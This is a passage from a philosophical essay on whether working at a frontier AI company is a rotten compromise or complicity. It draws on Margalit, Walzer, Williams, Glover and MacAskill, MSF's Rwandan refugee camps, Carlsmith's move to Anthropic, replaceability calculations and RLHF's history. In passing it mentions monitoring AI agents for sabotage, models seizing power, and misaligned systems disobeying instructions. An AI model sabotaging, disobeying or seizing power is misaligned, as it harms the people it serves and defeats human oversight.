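On this definition, bargaining with Nazis to save lives can be bad without being rotten. In 1944 Rudolf Kasztner and other Jewish leaders in Budapest paid the SS to let a train carry nearly 1,700 people out of Hungary. The deal enriched murderers and left a few people to choose who would live. But the regime didn't depend on the money, so the payment didn't establish or maintain it. Adolf Eichmann's offer that year to trade a million Jews for 10,000 trucks is a harder case, because the trucks would have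 helped the German army. Anyone defending acceptance would have had to rely on Margalit's exception.

This is in some tension with what Margalit says about Munich. If Hitler's signature was enough to make that agreement rotten, a ransom paid to his officers should be rotten too. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to say that signing at Munich meant treating the Nazi government as a legitimate partner in settling the future of Europe, while paying a ransom means recognising only that the kidnapper has hostages.

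### Could a job at an AI company be a rotten compromise?

Margalit wrote about agreements between states and political groups, and he set personal pacts aside. An insider can still ask whether his definition fits their own situation.

The case for calling a compromise always wrong is strongest when the leaders welcome AI succession. Someone who thinks humanity should make way for a better kind of mind denies that being human gives people any special claim to a future. This view rejects the premise on which Margalit thinks morality depends, although unlike Nazi racism it ranks no group of people below another. Succession would also be permanent, and its victims would have no part in the agreement. Margalit's objection to sacrificing a living generation applies almost word for word to a plan that gives up everyone now alive for digital descendants.

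But the definition requires cruelty as well as humiliation. A painless extinction might involve no cruelty, and no one would be left to suffer under a regime afterwards. Most AI executives also don't appear to want AI to replace humanity. Leaders who risk that outcome to cure diseases may be horribly reckless, but they haven't denied that people matter. Leaders who favour handing control to benevolent AI systems would be treating adults rather like children, which is objectionable in a different way from treating them as nonhuman.

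Margalit makes such distinctions himself. According to a review in Commonweal, he thinks compromise with Stalin's regime was more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's, because Stalin's, though cruel and humiliating, did not in principle exclude anyone from humanity. If that difference matters in judging compromise with Stalin, it must also matter in judging compromise with an executive who has killed nobody and says he wants everyone to live.

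What the contract does also matters. Someone hired to monitor AI agents for signs of sabotage, who believes in good faith that this makes replacement less likely, isn't agreeing to establish anything inhuman. Someone who joins a project meant to bring about succession, and whose work would speed it up, comes much closer to doing so, as does a researcher who promises its leaders silence in return for influence over the successor's values.

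On balance, an ordinary safety job at a company whose leaders merely accept the risk isn't a rotten compromise, but a job that advances deliberate succession probably is one in spirit, even where it doesn't strictly meet Margalit's definition. He had in mind victims who go on living in misery, so his definition doesn't quite cover an agreement that helps to kill everybody quickly, although that would be worse than nearly anything it does cover. An insider who has shown that a deal isn't rotten may therefore still be committing a graver wrong.

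### The camps in Zaire and Tanzania

Aid workers in the refugee camps that Lepora and Goodin discuss in *On complicity and compromise* had to make such a judgment with lives at stake. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered between 800,000 and a million Tutsi, along with many Hutu who opposed the killing. When a rebel army defeated them, the organisers fled abroad and took hundreds of thousands of civilians with them, some under threat. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026), a case study published by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), reproduces faxes, minutes and recollections from aid workers in the camps.

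At first there was little to debate. Cholera reached Goma, in Zaire, on 19 July, and a chronology from MSF (2025) lists 20,000 deaths there by 27 July. To organise so many refugees, the aid agencies relied on the officials who had governed them in Rwanda. In Tanzania the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, paid local mayors $24 a month to work as assistants, including some whom Tutsi survivors accused of organising massacres.

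These leaders drew up the lists for food distribution. At Katale, near Goma, the official register had 220,000 names, but one aid coordinator put the true number at no more than 140,000. Even so, a tenth of the refugees were malnourished. The leaders took a cut of rations and of local aid workers' wages. Their militias trained for a new war and killed people who wanted to go home.

In mid-October MSF's coordinators met in the Rwandan capital, Kigali. MSF's national sections make their own decisions, and all of them found the situation intolerable. They agreed to press for international action for six weeks and then meet again, but they set no firm criteria for what would count as progress. The French section thought it had agreed to leave if nothing changed, while the Dutch section thought it had agreed to reconsider.

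On 28 October, after only two of the six weeks, the French board voted to withdraw from all the camps. Fiona Terry, who ran the section's work in Tanzania, was sympathetic to leaving but furious that Paris had consulted her and then apparently ignored her answer. She also objected that the leaders in her camps weren't stealing much aid.

Dominique Martin, a programme manager in Paris, replied that theft was a secondary issue. His main objection was that MSF's presence made the killers stronger and more legitimate, which would still be true if every sack of flour reached the right family. He wrote that MSF had no obligation to help everywhere, only to respect its own principles, and that refugees were "not just bellies". The French also argued that the worst of the medical emergency had passed, and they hoped their departure would shock governments into acting.

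The people who wanted to stay gave different reasons. Wouter Kok, the Dutch coordinator in Tanzania, thought that doctors who withheld care because killers might benefit were acting as judges and carrying out the sentence. José Antonio Bastos of the Spanish section worried about punishing the innocent, since a camp population of 400,000 might include 50,000 militiamen. Some Dutch staff said MSF could report on the camps only while it was in them. Alex Parisel, the Belgian coordinator in Goma, called withdrawal "a synonym for silence" and proposed "humanitarian resistance", which meant treating patients while fighting the leaders' control from inside.

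### What leaving and staying achieved

The French left the Bukavu camps in Zaire on 14 November and the Tanzanian camps in December. Governments did little in response. On 30 November the UN Security Council indefinitely postponed a plan for an international force to secure the camps. When Terry explained the Tanzanian withdrawal to reporters in Nairobi just before Christmas, many were more interested in the peanut butter and chilli con carne in the refugees' meals. The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* attributed the French withdrawal to the refugees eating better than the local population. The Dutch section even offered to take over the French programmes at one Tanzanian camp, but another charity eventually did. Leaving did earn the French some credibility. An American official told Terry that governments would take their concerns more seriously than other agencies' because they had left.

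Parisel's resistance produced more tangible results. The Belgians helped push through a headcount, which showed that the leaders had inflated the population of one camp by 30%. They cut local wages so that the leaders had less to tax. After looters attacked a feeding centre, the Belgians closed it and loaded the equipment onto a lorry while 3,000 men with machetes stood around them. In January 1995 the Belgian board heard that little aid was going astray and that refugees had become more willing to talk about going home. But the leaders stayed in charge. In July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave as well because, Binet records, the situation hadn't improved. In late 1996 the Rwandan army and its Zairean allies broke up the camps by force, and a great many refugees died.

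The French seem to have been right that no reform within the agencies' power would weaken the killers' control, but the Belgians were right that there was some room for manoeuvre, and sick people got treatment because the Belgians stayed. Nobody found out what would have happened if the agencies had left together. Fifteen of them had threatened to do so in early November. Parisel thought the threat had far more impact than the French withdrawal, but even he doubted that all fifteen would have gone.

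In July, working with the camp leaders probably met Margalit's definition of a rotten compromise, but also his exception, since without help the refugees would have died in enormous numbers. By mid-November, a doctor at the Belgian sites put the death rate at 1.1 per 10,000 people a day, which he considered typical for Africa. The arrangement had become harder to excuse, although its terms had hardly changed. An insider who took a job in an emergency therefore can't assume that the original justification still holds a few years later.

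The reasons for staying can also change, as Françoise Bouchet-Saulnier, the French section's legal adviser, saw at MSF. The sections had begun a joint report on the camps to explain why they were leaving, but some colleagues later argued that MSF had to stay to keep the report up to date. A safety researcher could easily do the same, documenting a company's recklessness in preparation for resigning and then staying to finish the file.

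The comparison with AI companies is limited, because AI executives aren't mass murderers, and a patient with malaria loses something much more definite when a doctor leaves than the public loses when a researcher resigns. But the French argument about legitimacy requires only that respectable people's presence helps a dangerous project continue, and that is a real possibility in AI.

### Can you do the right thing and still be guilty?

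If an insider's agreement isn't rotten and staying is the best thing to do, then on one view the insider has nothing to regret except the circumstances. The American political theorist Michael Walzer disagreed. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) describes a politician who comes to power promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colony, he learns that bombs hidden in apartment buildings will go off within a day, and that a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. Although he believes torture is always wrong, he orders the rebel leader tortured to save the people in the buildings.

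Walzer thinks we should want the politician to give the order, but that he is still guilty of a moral crime. The politician should feel guilty and not just sad, because he knows that he has wronged someone, whereas Saint Augustine's soldier can be sad about killing in a just war while believing he does no wrong. The politician's willingness to admit his guilt is our only evidence that he is a good man: "it is by his dirty hands that we know him." We would worry about a politician who felt no guilt, and also about one who let the bombs explode to avoid feeling it.

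The obvious objection is that this is contradictory, because if the politician ought to order the torture, ordering it can't also be wrong. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought such conflicts were only apparent. When the simple rules we learn as children clash with more careful thought, he held, we should follow the careful thought. Guilt may still be useful, because people who feel it won't break good rules lightly. Others would narrow the rule to exclude the justified case.

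Walzer replies to Hare that guilt is useful only to people who believe they are guilty. Once you accept that you did nothing wrong and that the feeling is just a helpful habit, it ought to fade. He gives the example of a firing squad in which some members are given blanks, so that none of them knows who fired a fatal shot. If a soldier thinks the execution is just, we can be glad that the trick spares him some distress. But if he believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason, the trick shouldn't comfort him, and if it does, he didn't hold the belief seriously. Large AI projects work a little like this, though nobody planned it, because hundreds of people contribute to a model and nobody can say whose work made it dangerous. A researcher who truly thinks the model might kill everyone shouldn't find much relief in that uncertainty.

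Most of the contradiction disappears if we separate what someone should do from whether anyone can fairly complain afterwards. If you miss a friend's wedding because you stopped to help at a car crash, you did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an apology. Walzer mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations. Such a duty is less than the guilt Walzer wants, but it involves no paradox and is enough to count as a moral remainder.

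### Integrity and self-indulgence

An insider might accept all this and still refuse to stay, because they think there are some things they should not do themselves. The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of taking that thought seriously. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagines a traveller in South America who comes across a captain about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers the traveller a deal in which, if he shoots one villager himself, the other nineteen will go free.

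Bernard Williams imagined a traveller who can stop a captain from killing twenty villagers by shooting one of them himself. Utilitarians find the choice easy because they hold people as responsible for harms they fail to prevent as for harms they cause. Williams thought the traveller should probably shoot, but that anyone who found the choice easy had overlooked the difference between killing one villager himself and failing to stop the captain from killing twenty. People build their lives around commitments, and Williams thought it an attack on their integrity to demand that they drop these whenever someone else's plans change which action has the best outcome. His other famous example, a chemist offered a job in weapons research, is more relevant to the question of replaceability.

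Integrity doesn't settle whether an AI researcher should work on a dangerous project. Someone who entered the field to protect people from AI might see that commitment as a reason never to help build a dangerous model, or as a reason never to leave the people who build it unwatched.

Critics often call refusal self-indulgent, since the refuser seems to care more about staying blameless than about the people who will suffer. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), Bernard Williams argued that this charge is fair when someone is really concerned with their own image as a virtuous person, but not when they refuse because of what the act would do to others. On his view, people have integrity when they act on what they most deeply care about. They needn't be thinking about themselves, because integrity isn't itself a motive.

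Both attitudes appeared in the argument over the camps. Bastos remembered the French leaders saying that when they looked in the mirror they saw an accomplice to genocide, which he thought was a caricature. That remark is open to the charge, but Martin's fax to Terry isn't, because he denied that the issue was one of good conscience and wrote about how MSF's presence helped the killers.

The charge can apply equally to people who stay. Walzer was wary of the "suffering servant", the leader who does terrible things and lets everyone know how much he suffers for it. An insider can also enjoy the role of the tormented but responsible colleague, and staying pays better than resigning.

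### What an insider would still owe

If staying is right but leaves a moral remainder, the insider has to do something about it. The least demanding step is to admit the specific wrong. For example, an insider could say, "My evaluations helped the company release this model three months earlier, and I think that added to the danger." Unlike "We live with difficult trade-offs," this identifies what the insider did wrong and lets other people check whether the trade was worth making.

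Good work elsewhere doesn't cancel the wrong, so the insider also shouldn't treat past successes as an excuse for further wrongs. Bernard Williams thought that politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things that are necessary are the most likely to avoid those that aren't. Someone who feels excused in advance will lose that reluctance.

Accepting blame is harder. Walzer compared three views of what a politician with dirty hands should expect. For Machiavelli, a politician who succeeds wins glory and people forget his crimes. For the sociologist Max Weber, the politician suffers inwardly, but this lets him choose his own punishment. Walzer preferred the view in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for a cause and accept execution for it. He thought Camus's version extreme, but it at least makes us ask what penalty would fit the crime. In a milder precedent,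 the fourth-century bishop Basil suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should stay away from communion for three years.

Nobody will impose a penalty like that on an AI researcher whose work was legal. The researcher could still accept some penalties voluntarily. They could testify frankly to an inquiry, face public criticism without hiding behind the company's press office, or give away the profit on shares that rose because of a release they thought reckless. But researchers can come to treat donations as permission to continue, so a gift shouldn't count as a reason to take part in the next release.

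The politician in Walzer's story can apologise to the man he had tortured, or compensate him, but if AI systems drive humanity to extinction, nobody will be left to receive an apology. An insider therefore has to meet any obligations to the people they put at risk beforehand, mostly by telling them about the danger and supporting rules that would let those people limit it.

### Who gave the insider permission?

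Unlike AI insiders, Walzer's politicians ask for votes and claim to act in the public's name, and voters can remove them. Walzer thinks that someone who runs for office has committed to supporters to do what is needed, within limits, and so may have no right to keep clean hands. The rest of us, he says, probably do have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things.

So an AI researcher isn't obliged to stay and get their hands dirty on humanity's behalf. It is harder to say whether they are even allowed to. A company hired them and its executives can dismiss them, but the public that bears the risk can do neither. Winning an election doesn't authorise a politician to order torture either, but it does make them answerable to the public if they do.

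One reply is that nobody needs a mandate to prevent harm. A passer-by doesn't need one to pull a child out of the road. MSF had no mandate from the refugees or any government, and few people think this made it wrong to treat cholera. If the researcher's work only reduces danger, this reply seems good enough.

It's much weaker when the work adds danger now in the hope of reducing it later. Insiders who support racing ahead under plan C are risking other people's lives. They might appeal to the idea of a "supreme emergency" in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* treats as part of the same tradition. In such an emergency, the danger is so terrible and so close that leaders may override even basic moral rules. Walzer's main example was Britain facing a Nazi victory. But an AI company that races helps create the emergency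 it appeals to, which Britain hadn't done. And even in 1940, the decision belonged to a government that answered to Parliament, not to the engineers who built the bombers.

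## Does it matter that someone worse would take the job?

An insider accused of complicity can reply that the company would fill the job within weeks, perhaps with someone who cares less about the danger. If that is true, resigning would free the insider from complicity but make everyone else slightly less safe.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* abridges Williams's fictional case of George, a chemist who has just finished a PhD and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't take it because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but points out that the work will continue without George, and that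 the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

Spelled out, the older chemist's argument is:

1. If George says no, the laboratory will hire someone else.
2. So the effect of saying yes is the difference between what George would do in the job and what that person would do.
3. That person would advance the research further than George.
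4. So there will be less harm in the world if George takes the job.
5. George should do whatever leads to the least harm.

The claim that someone worse would take the job is the replaceability argument. A safety researcher at an AI company can use it too, except that the likely replacement would do less good rather than more harm.

Williams accepted the older chemist's facts but rejected the conclusion. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), he wrote that it is "not hard to see" that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case. Yet he thought the traveller who can save nineteen villagers by shooting a twentieth should probably shoot. He only sketched his reasons for treating the cases differently, but he asked how much it matters that the people at risk are real and standing in front of you. The villagers beg the traveller to accept, whereas nobody can identify the people George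 would protect by working slowly.

AI insiders are like George in that they can't identify the particular people they hope to save. But they have more at stake. A keener chemist would speed up one weapons programme slightly, while a careless safety researcher might miss the warning that could have prevented AI from replacing humans.

### Does one person really make no difference?

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, begins with a very similar case, a scientist who admits that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover notes that somebody will always come forward to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so the excuse seems to cover almost any evil. But he finds it hard to refute because he judges acts right or wrong by their consequences, and so has no grounds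 for calling an act wrong if it truly makes no difference.

Glover first deals with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have qualms about doing it again, but they realize that each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody would notice one missing bean. So each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that harms too small to notice still count as fractions. If a hundred acts like yours add up to a noticeable harm, you did a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

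People make the bandits' mistake about AI. 80,000 Hours advises people on doing good through their careers, and its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) quotes an anonymous adviser who defended taking jobs that make AI more capable. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the total. On Glover's principle, a six-thousandth of a 10% chance of human extinction is still about 130,000 expected deaths. The adviser thought the experience would help safety by more than this harm. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments, though it doesn't reject them all.

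The principle of divisibility doesn't help with George's case, however, because if one bandit stays at home and his cousin takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. Glover answers "someone else will do it" by identifying several side effects that the excuse leaves out.

If a scientist takes a weapons job to keep out a worse rival, the rival will find other work, which may or may not be useful. If the rival takes it, the scientist can look for the most useful research available. Accepting the job also makes weapons work slightly more respectable among colleagues who know the scientist. Refusing on principle makes it slightly less respectable, an effect the rival's failure to get the job would not have. A scientist who refuses can also campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite.

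Glover also worries about the scientist who plans to take the job and do it badly, working just hard enough to avoid being fired. It is hard to lie at work every day without starting to lie elsewhere. Even a scientist who manages it may feel self-disgust at each lie, however good the reasons for taking the job.

These side effects won't always be large enough to justify refusing the job. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a big family and no other prospects might have good reason to accept. Few people would notice if that scientist refused, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make a big difference. Williams made the same point about George, who was too little known to set an example for anyone. Senior safety researchers at AI companies are less famous than Russell, but journalists report their resignations, so the side effects matter more for them than for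 George.

Some side effects can also grow. Glover calls these spirals, and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes the next more likely to sell. A resignation could start a spiral if it made the next one easier. But, as Glover says, it's usually impossible to predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

### From saving lives to harmful jobs

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) applies the argument to ordinary careers. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found 80,000 Hours, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity as a doctor and save ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, Sophie's real contribution is one life a week. MacAskill thinks she would do more good by taking a lucrative job and giving away most of the money, because whoever would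 otherwise take that job would probably give away very little.

MacAskill thought that taking a lucrative job in order to donate could be justified even if the job was harmful. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else in the job would have caused the same emissions, and she might cause less because she cares about the climate. Nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. He argued that the people most at risk from climate change would all want her to take the job.

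Speculating on wheat is harder to defend. Sophie would make different trades from her replacement, so different poor people would suffer from the price swings. If she does less harm overall than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, she is more like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die, and she needs to achieve a much greater good to justify the harm.

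An AI safety researcher is usually closer to the petrochemical engineer, since the people who bear any extra risk of extinction are also protected by the researcher's work. This isn't true of every danger. A researcher who makes a model less likely to seize power but helps the company release it sooner might expose particular people to fraud or cyberattacks they would otherwise have escaped.

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Most AI employees do their jobs as well as they can, so the comparison is too generous to them.

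Even MacAskill doesn't say that George should take the job. He grants Williams's verdict, because working on chemical weapons would violate George's deepest commitments. But he denies that integrity gives everyone a reason to refuse such work. Some people have no commitment against it, and others have one that rests on a mistake. If someone opposes oil companies only because they damage the climate, and would protect it by working for one, integrity should lead that person to take the job. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to support Karl Marx's research. In the same way, a researcher who objects to AI companies only because they are dangerous has no separate objection to a job that reduces the danger.

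80,000 Hours soon qualified the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of it, partly in defence of harmful jobs. The simple version overlooks that the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, that the best candidate may be far better than the next, and that the person who loses out will do something else. Todd still thought the argument showed that your real effect is smaller than it looks, but nobody knows how much smaller, and your work in a very harmful job could still do a lot of harm even if the real effect were half what it seems.

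In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, Todd and MacAskill (2017) concluded that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

### What "worse" means

80,000 Hours' current advice on working at AI companies, last updated substantially in August 2024, is that "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at these companies, including sales, recruitment and communications as well as engineering, mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless you trust the company enough to want it to succeed. Safety research, information security and some policy jobs can reduce the risk even at a company that increases it overall.

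The guide rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better is worse for the world. High salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. Even if the work would go ahead without you, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it yourself.

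"Someone worse" might mean someone less skilled or someone less ethical. George's rival has fewer scruples but would be better at the job, which is why the older chemist wants George to have it. An AI company that loses a brilliant and conscientious engineer from its training team may hire someone who is neither. If the first engineer's conscience never altered what they built, the weaker engineer will do less damage. When a researcher tests models for dangerous behaviour, skill and conscience usually both help to reduce harm, so safety staff can most plausibly say that their replacements would be worse.

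*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no AI company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. A researcher who does find something important may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

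In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In a public explanation of his decision, he put the probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

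Carlsmith nevertheless thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading company can study the most advanced models, set an example for the industry, and warn governments credibly, and he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But his case for joining doesn't depend on this. He accepts that, by default, an employee strengthens whatever the institution does, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. One person's work can still reduce the harm, sometimes by more than they add to it. So even if Anthropic makes the world more dangerous, not everyone who works there necessarily does.

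This seems logically right. A prison doctor can do more good than harm even if the prison does more harm than good. But almost anyone at any institution can claim to be like the doctor, and Carlsmith says people need to judge each case separately and correct for bias. To judge whether people may work for a harmful institution if their own work reduces harm, he relies largely on an intuition about people he knows, including Evan Hubinger and another Anthropic safety researcher, Ethan Perez. A reader who thinks they should all resign is unlikely to share that intuition.

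He also acknowledged weaknesses in his case, including that most of the risk from misaligned AI probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, so writing better instructions may not help much. He worried that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who work on AI safety, but joined anyway because he thought his background suited this job unusually well. He negotiated some freedom to publish and planned to accept shares in the company. Both are more relevant to his later judgement than to his argument for joining.

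### An invented example

Carlsmith gave no figures for his own effect on the risk, and nobody could estimate them with much confidence, but invented figures can still illustrate what the argument depends on. Suppose a safety researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe 0.020 percentage points by catching failures and raises it 0.010 points by helping the company move faster. A replacement would catch fewer failures, lowering the risk only 0.012 points, and would raise it by the same 0.010.

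| Choice | Risk removed | Risk added | Net reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Leave quietly, and a replacement takes over | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Staying therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.008 percentage points compared with a quiet exit. If the catastrophe is extinction, that means about 640,000 fewer expected deaths.

The researcher could also leave in public and explain why. Suppose this might prompt a reform worth 0.1 points, such as a law requiring independent tests before release. The replacement still takes over, so the researcher gives up the same 0.008 points in exchange for a chance of gaining 0.1 points. Leaving in public is better if that chance exceeds 8% (0.008 divided by 0.1). Whether an 8% chance is realistic depends on what real public exits have achieved.

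The threshold depends heavily on how good the replacement would be. If the replacement would remove 0.018 points instead of 0.012, staying is worth only 0.002 points more than leaving quietly, and a 2% chance of reform is enough to justify a public exit. If the replacement would be just as good, any chance of reform is enough.

Insiders usually have to guess how good their replacement would be, and they are likely to guess in their own favor. Bernhard Lösener, the Nazi official who drafted persecution laws and tried to narrow them, also appealed to what a successor would have done. AI companies presumably recruit safety researchers from people who care about safety, so the next candidate may be just as worried and slightly more skilled. An insider can at least look into this. Todd suggested asking a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and someone already in the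 job can find out who else applied.

A second weakness is that comparing yourself with a replacement can make a harmful job look worthwhile. Suppose the sceptical post is right about safety work, and all the figures for risk removed are four times too high. The researcher then removes 0.005 points of risk and adds 0.010, while the replacement would remove 0.003 and add 0.010. Staying is still 0.002 points better than leaving quietly, even though either person would make the world more dangerous. The difference is a reason to prefer this researcher to the replacement, but the net harm from both is a stronger reason to want nobody in the job.

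### When the company can't find anyone

The example also assumes that the company will certainly fill the post. If there is a 50% chance that the post stays empty, leaving quietly is worth only 0.001 points on average, and the advantage of staying rises from 0.008 to 0.009.

A shortage of candidates is a reason for good safety researchers to stay, but it is a reason for good engineers who make AI more capable to quit. Suppose such an engineer adds 0.030 points of risk and a replacement would add 0.028. If the company is certain to hire the replacement, quitting prevents only 0.002 points. If there is an even chance that it hires nobody, the expected risk after quitting is 0.014 points, so quitting prevents 0.016, eight times as much.

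The companies' shortage of talent may be easing. 80,000 Hours inferred a shortage from pay and hiring in 2024, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Companies may replace some departing engineers with more computing power. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours also tells staff at the leading AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". If so, a threat to leave would have more effect now than later, and an insider could also do any good that comes from staying more effectively now.

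The table also leaves out what the researcher does after leaving. If a job with a regulator would remove 0.009 points, leaving quietly is worth 0.011 in total, more than staying. But if the researcher stays, the rejected candidate will work somewhere else too. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when a skill is scarce, taking one job frees another applicant to fill a post that would have stayed empty. If the would-be replacement would remove 0.005 points at a university, staying is worth 0.015 and is again the better choice. An insider can't trace these effects very far, which is one reason to be suspicious of anyone who is sure of the answer.

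### When everyone reasons the same way

So far the calculation has taken everyone else's choices as given, but every colleague can make the same argument. Fanciullo's *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action* describes the general problem that arises when nobody's act makes a difference to a bad outcome. The effects of each act then give nobody a reason to refrain, so everyone goes ahead and the bad outcome follows.

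A post on the practical ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre raises a related difficulty for MacAskill. It quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who asks how much everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and answers, "More than they have ever made." Each trader could argue that someone else would have made the same deals, but that defence doesn't work for the industry as a whole.

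Glover doesn't think it helps to give the traditional response, "What if everyone did that?" If you describe the act fully, as taking a weapons job that an equally able scientist would otherwise take, everyone could do it with the same result as when one person does. If you leave out what other people will do, asking the question can lead to dangerous choices. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then find that it was the only one.

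Carlsmith considers a more sophisticated version about companies. If several of them reason alike, perhaps each should follow the policy it wants them all to follow, and stop racing. The race would then resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Carlsmith replies that some competitors appear determined to keep racing whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't depend on the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice to stop as part of a policy they would also adopt.

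"Someone worse would take the job" is a reasonable argument for a careful company with reckless rivals, provided the rivals are as reckless as they sound. Carlsmith thinks the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence anyway is the only viable justification for trying to build it, so a company that exaggerates its rivals' determination also makes its own justification look stronger than it is.

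The reply is less useful to an individual employee. Safety researchers at one company tend to share friends and reading lists, so if one concludes that staying is slightly better, the rest probably will too. Suppose ten researchers each face the figures in the table. A lone public exit has a 1% chance of causing the reform, so each correctly decides to stay. If all ten left together, the chance would be 90%. Leaving together would give up 0.08 points and gain 0.09 on average, so it would be better than staying.

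Thinking collectively doesn't always favour leaving. If the chance of reform were 70%, the ten would do better to stay, and if the company couldn't find ten decent replacements, leaving would be even worse. But the researchers can only find out which is better by talking to each other. Fanciullo thinks the way to solve such problems is to ensure that each person's act would make a difference. The ten could do that with a pact to leave only if all of them sign, since every signature would then be decisive.

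### Harm that someone else would have done

Even if a replacement would be worse, the insider is still the one who does the work. Todd observes that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Gardner makes the same point about accomplices with his case of the burglar's borrowed tools. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a ready replacement makes the insider's contribution less central, but no less close to the harm and no easier to reverse.

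In the invented example, the researcher who stays adds 0.010 percentage points of risk, or about 800,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction. The replacement would have added just as much. That matters a great deal to the decision to stay, but the researcher who stays is still the one who adds the risk.

Glover is impatient with people who care too much about whether evil comes through them. He thinks that those who refuse to act for this reason are often keeping their hands clean while others suffer for it. He recalls the old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover can admire a traveller who can't bring himself to shoot a villager. He has less patience for one who has read Williams and decides to protect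 his integrity when shooting would save nineteen lives.

The prospect of a worse replacement is a good reason not to resign merely to feel innocent. It doesn't show that an insider who stays is blameless, and Glover himself warns against confusing what someone should do with how to judge them. Insiders also shouldn't judge how they do the job by what a replacement would do. If our researcher could add 0.005 points instead of 0.010 by refusing the tasks that mostly speed up releases, the next person's willingness to do them all doesn't excuse doing them.

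## Can safety work help a dangerous project go ahead?

The safety researcher in the invented example added 0.010 points of risk by helping the company move faster. Critics of AI companies describe four ways that even someone who does only safety work can add risk. The research can make products better, gains in capability can pass for gains in safety, the researchers' good reputation can reassure people, and their reports can give executives grounds to proceed.

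### How human feedback reached the chatbots

The usual example of safety research that helped sell AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge what a model does and train it to do what they approve of. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a model might stop behaving well once it was strong enough. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so the deeper problems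 didn't interest them. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start trying to fix those problems.

It worked well enough that some of his team began putting it into products. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF.

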